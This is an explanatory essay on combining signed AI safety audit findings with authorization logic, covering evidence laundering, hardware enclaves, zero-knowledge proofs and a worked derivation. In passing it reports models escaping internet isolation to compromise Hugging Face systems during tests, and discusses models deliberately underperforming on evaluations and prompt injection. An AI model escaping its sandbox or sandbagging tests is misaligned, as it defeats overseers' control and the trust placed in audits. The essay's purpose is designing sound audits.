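# Combining Signed AI Safety Evaluations with Authorization Logic

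## Why signed evaluation findings are hard to combine

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards work. Outside auditors run some of these tests and can cryptographically sign their results, so that anyone can check where they came from. Authorization logic is a family of formal rules for deciding whose statements a computer should act on. Computer scientists began developing it around 1990 for networks of computers. The proposal is to apply it to signed evaluations. When several auditors have signed findings about the same model, a computer would use the rules to work out what follows from all the findings and to show whose statements each step relies on.

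In an invented example, a company wants to sell a model, M. Auditor A tests whether M would help someone make a biological weapon. Auditor B tests M's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Auditor C checks the company's security, particularly whether a thief could copy M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. R is a body that accredits auditors. V is a regulator who must decide whether M is acceptable to deploy. This makes V the relying party, the one who acts on the combined conclusion. A buyer or an insurer could also be the relying party.

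Each auditor signs a finding, a statement that a named model has, or was not found to have, a named property under stated conditions. Auditor A found that model M, with its safeguards on, gave no serious help on A's set of tasks. Auditor B found that the safeguards withstood nearly all of B's attacks. Auditor C found no way for an ordinary criminal group to reach M's weights.

Nobody has signed the statement V needs, "M is acceptable to deploy", so V has to infer it. A derived assurance is a conclusion that no auditor signed but that follows by the rules from what several auditors signed. Deriving one here takes more than counting three favourable results, because the results depend on each other. A's result holds only while the safeguards work, which is what B evaluated. B's result holds only while the weights are secure, which is what C evaluated, since a thief with a copy can remove the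 safeguards. If C considered only ordinary criminals and V is worried about a foreign intelligence service, the conclusion depends on whether the weights are secure against that service, which no auditor examined.

### What a signature proves

To sign a finding, an auditor's computer condenses the text into a short digest and transforms the digest with a private key that only the auditor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the text. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, because the signer cannot easily disown it. All of this depends on the private key staying secret, since anyone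 who steals an auditor's key can sign findings as that auditor.

V wants to know much more than that. For one thing, the finding may be false. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard format for signed digital claims, warns that being able to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a proposed format for signed records of AI decisions, likewise disclaims any assertion that a decision was correct or safe.

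A signature also doesn't show that the auditor was careful. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own pipeline for checking whether safety benchmarks measure what they should, and showed that implementation details hidden from readers can produce the conclusions. When they applied a six-point check to their results on two models and five benchmarks, none of the results counted as confirmed. The case study is small, but these problems arose without any dishonesty by the auditor. V often cannot judge how careful an auditor was, because most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model, according to *Audit Cards* (2025).

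A record can also be genuine but cover only part of what it seems to cover. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a provider of verification tools that took digests of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 of the addresses because its instrument might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A digest of part of a page can be correct and signed, but it is evidence only about that part.

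V also can't always rely on the date in a signed finding. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, points out that a signing time written inside a message gives no assurance of when the message was signed unless the reader can trust the source of the time. NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing that guidance, but only because other standards bodies now have fuller guidance on time-stamping. Even with a trustworthy date, V would know when A signed but not whether the finding still holds.

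Finally, the model that A tested may not be the model that customers use. A's signed text identifies the model only by the name "M", which the company can give to any model. One remedy is to include a digest of the weights in the finding. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does this. It runs the test inside sealed hardware, binds digests of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and is designed to post the signed record to a public log. Because of hardware limits, the prototype was tested with a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on ordinary hardware. The design lets a developer publish proof that one file is the compressed version of the other, but people must still judge whether a result for the compressed model is good enough for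 the uncompressed one.

### The basic vocabulary

A *principal* is anyone or anything that can make a statement, such as a person, an organisation, a program or a signing key. Auditor A and A's signing key are both principals.

The formula "A says s" records that a principal A supports a statement s, but it does not imply that s is true. Once V has checked the signature on A's finding, V can write "A says that M gave no serious help on these tasks". Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) add in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* that the formula means others may proceed as though A had uttered s, not necessarily that A did. They also distinguish saying from quoting. If the company's brochure reports that A found M safe, V has only "the company says that A says M is safe", and the company could be mistaken or lying.

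*Controls* expresses trust. "A controls s" means that if A says s, the relying party accepts s. V might let A control only statements about biological misuse. V has to make that decision itself, because a signature doesn't establish what A controls.

One principal *speaks for* another if V treats whatever the first says as something the second says too. For example, V never hears from auditor A directly and sees only data signed with A's key, so V needs to know that the key speaks for A.

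*Delegation* is a statement by one principal that another's statements count as its own, either on every subject or on a stated one. For example, R might sign an accreditation under which A's findings on biological misuse count as R's. A regulator who trusts R could then use those findings, even without having heard of A.

### Five routes to evidence laundering

Evidence laundering is any derivation whose conclusion looks better supported than the findings it is based on. There are at least five ways to do it with the running example.

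1. Someone rounds a weak test up to "passed". A tried forty prompts over two days and reported no serious help on those prompts, and the summary that reaches V reads "biological misuse: passed".
2. Someone applies a finding about one version to another. B attacked the safeguards of the March version of M, and the company attaches B's finding to the June version, which it has since retrained.
3. Someone counts one source twice. B did no biological testing and repeated A's result in the background section of its own report, and V records two auditors in agreement.
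4. Someone uses authority on one subject for another. C, whom V trusts on security, remarks in passing that M seems good at refusing dangerous requests, and V's records show the remark as a finding on safeguards.
5. Someone leaves out a withdrawn or unfavourable finding. A discovers a scoring error and withdraws its result, but the company sends V the old document, on which the signature still checks out.

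No one has to forge anything in these cases, and in most of them no one has to lie. Researchers have documented problems similar to some of these. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, uses "mislocation" for capability claims that give readers the wrong idea about which model the evidence describes and how that model was used. One of its questions is whether a published result for GPT-3.5, by then a very old model, is informative about what AI can currently do.

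Double counting can also happen without any copying, when sources that look separate share a flaw. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges, drawn from seven families of models, whose verdicts carried roughly as much information as two independent votes. Shared test data does similar damage. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, combined three scores computed on the same test sample into one compliance score. In simulations, margins of error meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so as rarely as 80.2% of the time when the calculation treated the three scores as independent. (In other scenarios the same mistake made the margins needlessly wide.)

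Authorization logic was built to stop misplaced authority. If V writes down exactly what C controls, V won't accept C's stray remark about something else. The logic also helps with plain copying, since a derivation that lists its signers will show that both results depend on A. It doesn't help when two auditors unknowingly used the same flawed questions, unless their findings record where the questions came from.

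### Where the logic came from

The logic came from the Systems Research Center of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker. The first version of *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1991) is dated 28 February 1991, and the journal version followed in 1993. The paper addressed a problem that arose as computing spread over many machines. The operating system on a single computer can identify the user who asks to delete a file, but on a network the request may pass from a user at a workstation through two operating systems and several programs to a server that has not dealt with any of them before and trusts them to different degrees.

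Abadi and colleagues reduced the server's problem to two questions: "who is speaking?" and "who is trusted?" The logic suits audit findings mainly because it separates who made a statement from whether the statement is true. A relying party can infer that a finding is true from an auditor's statement only where it has declared its trust in that auditor. Lampson and colleagues argued that every security system makes assumptions about trust, and that writing them down with exact rules leaves a record, so people who dislike a conclusion can find the assumption that produced it. Their argument applies well to audit findings too.

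Engineers have used the logic in working systems. Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* describes Grey, a system installed in part of Carnegie Mellon University that replaced door keys with mobile phones. To open Mike's door, Jon's phone had to assemble a proof that Mike would allow it, and it could request the missing piece from Mike's phone.

The calculus does not fit audits perfectly. Mike has authority over his door, so Jon may enter if Mike says so, but A has no such authority over whether M is dangerous. The calculus does allow factual statements (one of its examples is a statement about what someone's public key is), but then "A controls s" means that V is willing to take A's word for s, and A can be wrong. The 1993 calculus also leaves out timestamps and lifetimes, which matter a great deal for findings about a product that changes every few months.

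### What exists in 2026

Applying authorization logic to AI audits is a proposal. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published system that uses a logic of delegation to derive a conclusion from several auditors' signed findings about a frontier model, though various parts of such a system exist.

Signing single findings is the most advanced part of this work. Google (2025) announced an industry group to work on tamper-proof records for AI models, including evaluation results. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) then described signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", with a benchmark score as an example. Authorization logic would write such a claim as "A says s", where s is the statement that model X has property P. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that produces such records, but it has no rule for what to conclude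 when three auditors have each signed one.

The nearest direct work on combination is Zhao's 2026 conference paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*. Zhao gives each safety claim a machine-readable record and defines rules for merging records as developers assemble a system. For instance, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. Each record has six fields, for the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context, but none for the name of whoever makes the claim. Leaving out the name may do little harm inside one company's pipeline, but V is dealing with a developer and three auditors whose interests differ, so the name is the field that matters most to V.

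Most recent work that uses delegation is about what AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, may do. *ResidualAuth* (2026) covers agents whose permissions someone may later revoke, and it cites the 1993 calculus. *VERA* (2026) covers which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws one delegation in a network. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) is closest in structure to V's problem, because it uses fixed rules to turn attestations from several independent authorities into a decision. But the decision is whether an agent may take one particular action.

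*Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023) presents a logic for business conducted through signed digital evidence, with an operator for attestation and ways to define trust, delegation and revocation. This logic might also work for audits, but nobody appears to have tried it on evaluation findings. The broader problem of combining evidence is also open. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, includes among its objectives explaining what different pieces of evidence mean, when they stay valid and how they combine to support a claim about a whole system.

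## What a signed finding states

Before V's computer can apply rules to A's result, A has to write the result as a record with fixed fields, and the computer has to turn that record into a formula. Several ways of laundering evidence start with a missing field. If the record doesn't identify the version of M, for example, the company can attach the record to any version.

### A's finding as a record

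Here is A's finding in full, with invented values.

| Field | Entry in A's record |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Auditor A, signing with A's key |
| Subject | M as deployed in March 2026: digests of the weights, the system prompt and the filter software; no tools |
| Property | Serious help with making a biological weapon, as defined in version 2 of A's rubric |
| Test | Task set T, version 1.3, with its digest; forty prompts; two biologists as graders |
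| Effort | Two days; one attempt per prompt; no attempt to get round the safeguards |
| Access | The chat interface that customers use, with safeguards on; no access to the weights |
| Result | Serious help on 0 of 40 prompts; 95% upper limit of 7.2% |
| Date | Tested on 2 and 3 March 2026; signed on 9 March |
| Assumptions | The company gave A access to the system it named; M did not underperform on purpose |

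The issuer should be whoever ran the test. If B repeats A's result in its own report, B's record should contain "A says" so that V can see there was only one test.

The subject takes the most care to specify. Changing a single number in the weights changes their digest, so a finding tied to the March digest won't match the retrained June version. But the weights are only part of what A tested. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access got round the restriction and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the isolation and tool access belonged to the software around the models, not to the weights. V couldn't determine either from a record that identified only the weights. Their proposed log for coding agents also has separate fields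 for the model requested and the model that ran.

Because the match must be exact, even a one-word change to the system prompt also breaks it. V then needs someone to sign a statement that the change does not affect this property, and V has to decide whether to believe it. The first assumption is included because A copied the digest of the weights from the company. A worked through a chat interface and never saw the weights, so it could not compute the digest itself.

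The property needs a definition, and usually a comparison. "Serious help" could mean more help than a search engine gives, or more than last year's models gave. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues that a claim without its comparator is missing part of its meaning. The test field should also identify the graders. When a grader is an AI model, its version and instructions affect the score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar case, in which an AI model scores grant applications. It proposes a signed bundle that ties the score to digests of the application, the model and the rubric.

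V can use the effort and access fields to judge how hard A looked. According to Samadi, testing under OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities is meant to approximate what a capable adversary could get out of a model. Testers use the best available supporting software and, where necessary, versions of the model with almost no safety refusals. Even so, a single round of such testing counts only as a lower bound on what the model can do. A tested for two days with the safeguards on, which is far less thorough, and V knows this only because the record includes both fields.

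The finding should include the result's uncertainty. Suppose A's forty prompts were a random sample of the dangerous requests V worries about, and M gives serious help on a fraction p of such requests. The chance of seeing no serious help in forty tries is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%. So A's result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with M giving serious help on one dangerous request in fourteen. A would need 299 prompts with no serious help to bring the upper limit on p below 1%. Since A didn't pick its prompts at random, the 7.2% is only a rough guide.

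The dates let V set a limit on how old a finding may be, and a record can carry an expiry date as well.

### From record to formula

V already holds the statement that A's key speaks for A, so a valid signature gives V this formula:

```
A says ( if served(D) then notfound(help, D, T, E, 0 of 40, 3 March 2026) )
```

"Help" means serious help with making a biological weapon, as A's rubric defines it. D is the list of digests in the subject field, T is the task set, and E is the effort and access. The condition served(D) means that the company actually gave A access to system D. V needs some reason to accept that condition before using the rest of the formula, such as a statement from someone V trusts or one of the technical proofs described below. If V also accepts that A controls reports of A's own tests, V can derive notfound(help, D, T, E), where the score and date are omitted for brevity.

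This formula should not include the assumption that M did not underperform on purpose. Even if it did, A still found nothing, so notfound is still true. The assumption matters when V tries to conclude something about M itself.

### Why "not found" is different from "absent"

V could easily confuse three things:

- A says notfound(help, D, T, E). A ran the test and it turned up nothing.
- A says not help(D). A vouches that the system cannot give such help.
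- A has never said help(D). V has no such statement on file, perhaps because nobody ran a test.

A signed only the first statement. A programmer who encodes it as the second attributes to A a claim that A didn't make, and every conclusion the rules derive from that claim will depend on a false attribution. The third statement isn't a finding, and a system that treats it as favorable evidence would reward a company for avoiding tests.

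V can get from "not found" to "absent", but only with an extra premise:

1. notfound(help, D, T, E), which V accepts from A.
2. If help(D), then test T with effort E would have found it.
3. Therefore, not help(D).

A's forty prompts can't establish the second line, the bridge, because it concerns how good the test is. So someone has to assert it separately, and V has to decide whether that person controls such statements. One way to support the bridge would be to run T, with the same effort, on a model already known to give serious help and see whether T detects that help. M might still differ from that model, for instance by underperforming when tested.

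The bridge is probably false for the threat V has in mind. Someone who wants a biological weapon will not stop after asking once, and A did not try to get round the safeguards. Samadi describes a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The report found that testing with attacks that aren't adapted to the defence can produce false confidence. V could draw a weaker conclusion, that M gives serious help on fewer than 7.2% of requests like A's when asked once. This needs a weaker bridge, that A's prompts are a fair sample of such requests.

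A positive finding needs no such bridge. If M gave serious help on prompt 17, then M can give serious help, provided the graders judged the answer correctly. An encoding therefore needs separate predicates for "found" and "not found", with different rules for each.

The same problem already exists in ordinary software rules. One of the sample policies in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* lets an AI agent release software only if the number of critical vulnerabilities equals zero. That number comes from a security scan, which counts only the vulnerabilities it finds, so the policy assumes the scan missed no critical ones. The system does handle missing attestations safely, refusing the action if any required one is absent.

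### One word for two properties

Suppose B reports that M is robust, meaning that its safeguards stopped at least 95% of B's attacks. Another auditor also reports that M is robust, but means that its accuracy on a maths test barely drops when the questions contain typing errors. V has a rule that accepts any property on which two auditors agree. V's computer turns both findings into robust(D), the rule applies, and V concludes that two auditors have confirmed M's robustness. Every step is valid, because the rules only compare symbols and the symbols are the same. But the auditors tested different properties and haven't confirmed each other's results, a problem called predicate mismatch.

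The remedy is to include the definition in the name, so that B's finding becomes robust-B(D) and doesn't match the other auditor's. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* does something like this when it merges signed records. If two sources supply a field with the same name, the system adds the source to the name. The drawback is that two auditors who measured the same thing won't count as agreeing until someone signs a statement that their definitions match. V should accept this limitation, since missing a real agreement is usually less dangerous than recording a false one.

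Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, distinguish whether a record follows an agreed schema from whether it is authentic and whether it is sufficient for a decision. A shared schema helps with mismatched names, but it can still hide differences if its categories are too broad. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" risk for persuasion. As Samadi explains, the model's text only marginally crossed the line from low to medium, and OpenAI classed its voice as low risk. A formula containing only the overall rating would match OpenAI's label, but a buyer who planned to use only the voice feature would overestimate the persuasion risk.

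### Existing formats

An attestation is a signed statement about a past event or the state of a system. Software engineers have several formats for attestations, and A could use some of them unchanged.

The most general is in-toto, a framework for signing the steps that produce a piece of software. As Kainan and Hershman describe it, an in-toto statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate, all inside a signed envelope. A could put its digests in the subject and the other fields in the predicate. The predicate type is a web address that identifies the kind of claim, so it is also a natural place to link to A's definition of the property. But the envelope does not prevent someone from deleting an unfavourable record.

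Other formats cover parts of what a finding needs. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, signs a list of digests of a model's files. That fills in most of A's subject field but includes no claim about the model's behaviour. SLSA, a set of security standards for building software, has a verification summary in which a verifier states that an item passed or failed a named policy. This is closer to V's final conclusion than to A's finding. It saves the next reader from repeating the checks, but a reader who sees "passed" without looking up the policy learns very little. CycloneDX, a format for listing what a product contains, has attestations that link a requirement to claims and to the evidence for and against them, with separate scores for conformance and confidence. An auditor could use the counter-evidence field to report unfavourable results alongside favourable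 ones.

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another what software it is running. The IETF, an internet standards body, describes an architecture for it in RFC 9334, which *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) summarises. A device produces *evidence* about its state, such as signed digests of the software it has loaded. A separate verifier *appraises* the evidence by comparing it with known-good values and with the hardware maker's statements about the device. The relying party then acts on the verifier's result.

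The same split would suit audits. "Serious help on 0 of 40 prompts" is evidence, and "that is good enough for deployment" is an appraisal. If different principals sign the two statements, V can accept A's count without accepting A's opinion that the result is good enough.

Sokolov tried the hardware version on a simulated security chip. When he changed the digest that stood for the model, the verifier reported a mismatch. It also detected an old record he replayed and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine chip signature. The trial shows that the protocol works, but not how secure a real chip would be.

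Evaluation tools have been slow to adopt signing. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents. Its reports are still unsigned, so anyone who handles them could edit them, but its developers plan to add digests and signatures.

### Proving in hardware that a test ran

So far V has had to take A's word that the test happened as described, and A has had to take the company's word about which model it was testing. Secure hardware can replace much of this trust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. A test in an enclave works roughly like this:

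1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a digest of the software inside it and signs the digest.
3. The company and the auditor each check that the digest matches software they have agreed to. The company then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
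4. The enclave runs the test and signs the result together with digests of the model and the test.

Schnabl and colleagues add a step that connects the audit to the model customers use. The company serves customers from an enclave too, and this enclave shuts down if the digest of the loaded model doesn't match that of the audited model. Each reply then carries a signed link back to the audit.

The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for ordinary processors without an enclave.) The enclave only about doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from having to run the model without a GPU.

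Newer GPUs can work inside an enclave, which removes most of that penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used such a GPU to test a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from a private reserve that no model had processed, and the enclave hid them from Google and hid the model's weights from the auditor, AVERI. A 2024 pilot with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues report no scores from the Gemini test, and they say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

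The pilot also still required trust in several places. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary, and it accepted the arrangement knowing this. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its digest. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the model's owner helped both produce the evidence and appraise it. AVERI's staff graded the answers outside the enclave, so V would still have to trust their grades.

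Even with a perfect setup, V must accept statements from one more principal, the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers so that V can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's enclave could then leak the weights or the test.

### Proving it with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model evaluations. The provider publishes a digest of its secret weights and converts the model into a large system of equations. For each test question, it produces a proof that the model with that digest gave that answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. A customer who later doubts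 that an answer came from the tested model can challenge the provider to prove it.

South and colleagues could do this only for tiny models. A proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took under three seconds. Other systems have handled much larger models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list their reported performance in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, but warn that differences in hardware and security make the figures hard to compare. One of these systems, zkLLM (2024), proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in under fifteen minutes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to an audit because it proves that a fixed version of a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. Xia and colleagues report that this took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens, counting only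 the operations that the proof covers.

*Sable* (Solberg 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving A's forty prompts at that length each would take about an hour and cost under three dollars. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

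FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at roughly 111 tokens a second on one GPU. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

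That is still a lot of money for a large audit, but for a small one like A's the more serious problem is what the proof covers. Both systems prove the behaviour of a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't quite match the original. Solberg found that the two versions of Sable's 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, the two versions differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. So the subject field has to identify the whole-number version, and unless the company serves that version to customers, V needs a reason to think the finding also holds for the model they use. By default, FlashProve also checks only one token per proof, so it doesn't detect when someone has cut a reply short. In a test for dangerous help, a company could cut M's answers off just before the dangerous part.

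Some tests are also hard to put inside a proof. South and colleagues found multiple-choice questions straightforward to include, but proving a score on a coding test while keeping the code secret is much harder, because the proof must also cover running the code. Nobody can prove the judgement of A's two biologists this way, so their grades would remain signed statements.

With a complete proof of the run, V would no longer need to trust A or the company about which system gave which answers. V would still need the bridge, the premise that T would have found the capability if M had it. South and colleagues concede that their attestations are "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If A's forty prompts were too easy, the proof would show only that M gave no serious help on those prompts.

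## Deriving a conclusion from signed statements

V now holds statements from A, B and C in a form a computer can use. To derive "M is acceptable to deploy" from them, the computer needs rules of inference. Abadi and colleagues published a calculus in 1993 that supplies a small set of these rules, and later authorization logics build on it.

### The core rules

The calculus starts with ordinary logic. If V accepts s and accepts that s implies t, V can conclude t. The calculus then adds rules about principals. An arrow here means "if ... then".

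```
Closure:     (A says (s → t)) and (A says s)  →  (A says t)
Speaks for:  (A speaks for B) and (A says s)  →  (B says s)
Chaining:    (A speaks for B) and (B speaks for C)  →  (A speaks for C)
Controls:    "A controls s" is short for (A says s) → s
Handoff:     (B says (A speaks for B))  →  (A speaks for B)
```

Closure means that principals say whatever follows from what they have said. If A signs "if the safeguards hold, M is safe" and, in another document, "the safeguards hold", then A says that M is safe, even though A never wrote that sentence. Auditors should therefore think about how their findings combine before they sign them. An auditor who signs two contradictory findings has said everything, because anything follows from a contradiction. Principals also say every theorem of logic, which is harmless. (Some later logics add the unit axiom, which extends this to every true statement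 and is much less harmless.)

If A speaks for B, and V trusts B about something, V has to trust A about it too. This can seem backwards, since it gives an auditor's key at least as much authority as the auditor. These relations can also be chained, so V may end up relying on a contractor's contractor.

"Controls" is only an abbreviation. The rules can extend V's trust from one principal to another, but V must already trust at least one principal.

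Handoff lets a principal choose who speaks for it. Lampson and colleagues justify the rule by noting that B could get the same effect by repeating each of A's statements itself. But Abadi and colleagues declined to adopt it as a general axiom, because it would let any member of a group choose who else speaks for the group. If every accredited auditor speaks for the group of accredited auditors, any one of them could sign "my friend's firm speaks for the group", and by handoff the firm would speak for the group too. Lampson and colleagues concede in a footnote that the general rule is too powerful and that it is better to assume only some instances of it. V can do this by accepting, case by case, that B controls the statement "this key speaks for B".

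### From seven signatures to one conclusion

The derivation below is about the March version of M, which A's record identifies by its digests. V gets the auditors' keys in different ways so that the derivation uses each rule. V learns A's key from R, which certifies the keys of the auditors it accredits. B signed its finding with a new laboratory key, which it certified with its main key. V already knows C's key and the company's.

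The formulas use five predicates:

- served(M): the company gave A access to M itself and not to some other model.
- notfound(help, M): A's test of M found no serious help with making a biological weapon.
- robust-B(M): M's safeguards stopped at least 95% of B's attacks.
- notfound(route, M): C's test found no way for an ordinary criminal group to reach M's weights.
- secure(M): an ordinary criminal group cannot reach M's weights.

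Seven signed statements come from outside.

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | key-R says (key-A speaks for A) | R's certificate |
| 2 | key-A says (served(M) → notfound(help, M)) | A's finding |
| 3 | key-B says (lab-key speaks for B) | B's handoff |
| 4 | lab-key says robust-B(M) | B's finding |
| 5 | key-C says notfound(route, M) | C's finding |
| 6 | key-C says (notfound(route, M) → secure(M)) | C's published method |
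| 7 | company-key says served(M) | The company's statement |

V adds eleven premises of its own.

| Line | V's premise |
|---|---|
| 8 | key-R speaks for R |
| 9 | key-B speaks for B |
| 10 | key-C speaks for C |
| 11 | company-key speaks for the company |
| 12 | R controls (key-A speaks for A) |
| 13 | B controls (lab-key speaks for B) |
| 14 | The company controls served(M) |
| 15 | A controls (served(M) → notfound(help, M)) |
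| 16 | B controls robust-B(M) |
| 17 | C controls secure(M) |
| 18 | notfound(help, M) and robust-B(M) and secure(M) → acceptable(M) |

The rules do the rest.

| Line | Conclusion | From lines | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | R says (key-A speaks for A) | 1, 8 | Speaks for |
| 20 | key-A speaks for A | 19, 12 | Controls |
| 21 | A says (served(M) → notfound(help, M)) | 2, 20 | Speaks for |
| 22 | served(M) → notfound(help, M) | 21, 15 | Controls |
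| 23 | The company says served(M) | 7, 11 | Speaks for |
| 24 | served(M) | 23, 14 | Controls |
| 25 | notfound(help, M) | 22, 24 | Ordinary logic |
| 26 | B says (lab-key speaks for B) | 3, 9 | Speaks for |
| 27 | lab-key speaks for B | 26, 13 | Controls (one instance of handoff) |
| 28 | B says robust-B(M) | 4, 27 | Speaks for |
| 29 | robust-B(M) | 28, 16 | Controls |
| 30 | C says notfound(route, M) | 5, 10 | Speaks for |
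| 31 | C says (notfound(route, M) → secure(M)) | 6, 10 | Speaks for |
| 32 | C says secure(M) | 30, 31 | Closure |
| 33 | secure(M) | 32, 17 | Controls |
| 34 | acceptable(M) | 25, 29, 33, 18 | Ordinary logic |

Nobody signed line 34, so it is a derived assurance.

A signed only a conditional, and closure can't turn it into "A says notfound(help, M)", because A never said that the company gave it access to M. So in lines 21 to 25, V accepts the whole conditional from A and gets the "if" part from the company.

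V chose eleven of the eighteen starting lines, and these contain most of the judgement. V's boldest assumption, in line 18, is that a two-day test and one set of attacks are enough to infer "there is little to worry about" from "A and B found little". C signed its own inference of this kind in line 6, and V accepts it on C's word in line 17.

Suppose V decides not to rely on the company to say which model A tested, and deletes line 14. V still knows that the company says served(M) (line 23), but line 24 no longer follows. Line 25 then fails too, because it depends on applying the conditional in line 22 to line 24. The reasoning about B and C still holds, but the proof stops at line 34, which needs line 25. V can see that it needs another reason to believe served(M). Running the test in an enclave could provide one, although V would then need a new premise about the chip maker.

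V might also keep every trust premise but realize that it asked the wrong question. If line 18 required security against a foreign intelligence service, lines 19 to 33 would stay the same, but line 34 would fail because nobody has signed a statement about such an attacker.

### Principals built from other principals

V may not want to rely on A or B alone for some statement. The calculus therefore has a joint principal, "A and B", which says s exactly when A says s and B says s. The joint statement holds whether the auditors worked together, worked independently, or one copied the other's result. Abadi and colleagues also sketch an extension with variables, which would let V accept a statement from any two different members of a group and require some relation between the two. For example, V could require that the two auditors have no owner in common, but someone would then have to sign statements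 about who owns them.

When B says that A says s, the calculus writes the speaker as "B quoting A". A stronger compound, "B for A", also requires that A has delegated to B. In *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, Wobber, Abadi and colleagues compare this with a handoff, after which the conclusion reads "A says s" and no longer names B. "B for A" keeps both names. In the derivation above, line 28 reads "B says robust-B(M)" and doesn't mention the laboratory. If V cares which laboratory did the work, B should delegate using "for" instead of a handoff.

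A principal can also adopt a role to reduce its own authority. Suppose A uses grading software that it doesn't entirely trust. A could sign the software's output as "A as auto-grader", and V could refuse to rely on that output while accepting grades from A's biologists. A role can't add authority, because anything A says outright also counts as said in each of A's roles, but the reverse isn't true.

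Taos, an operating system built at DEC, used these compounds in practice. In one example from Wobber and colleagues, Bob logs in to a machine called Vax4 and sends a request to a file server. The server determines that the request comes from "(Vax4 as OS) for Bob", which means Vax4, running a particular operating system, acting on Bob's behalf. The server can then base its decision on the machine, the operating system and the user.

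None of this handles the case where two auditors each supply half of an argument. Suppose A says "if the safeguards hold, M is acceptable" and B says "the safeguards hold". The joint principal says neither sentence, because only one auditor signed each. Garg and Abadi, in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, allow principals to combine in the same ways as true-or-false statements. One such combination is the principal A ∨ B, which says everything that either A or B says.

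1. A says (hold(M) → acceptable(M)), by A's signature.
2. B says hold(M), by B's signature.
3. (A ∨ B) says (hold(M) → acceptable(M)), from 1.
4. (A ∨ B) says hold(M), from 2.
5. (A ∨ B) says acceptable(M), from 3 and 4 by closure.

The conclusion belongs to the blend. From these two signatures V can't derive that A says acceptable(M), or that B does.

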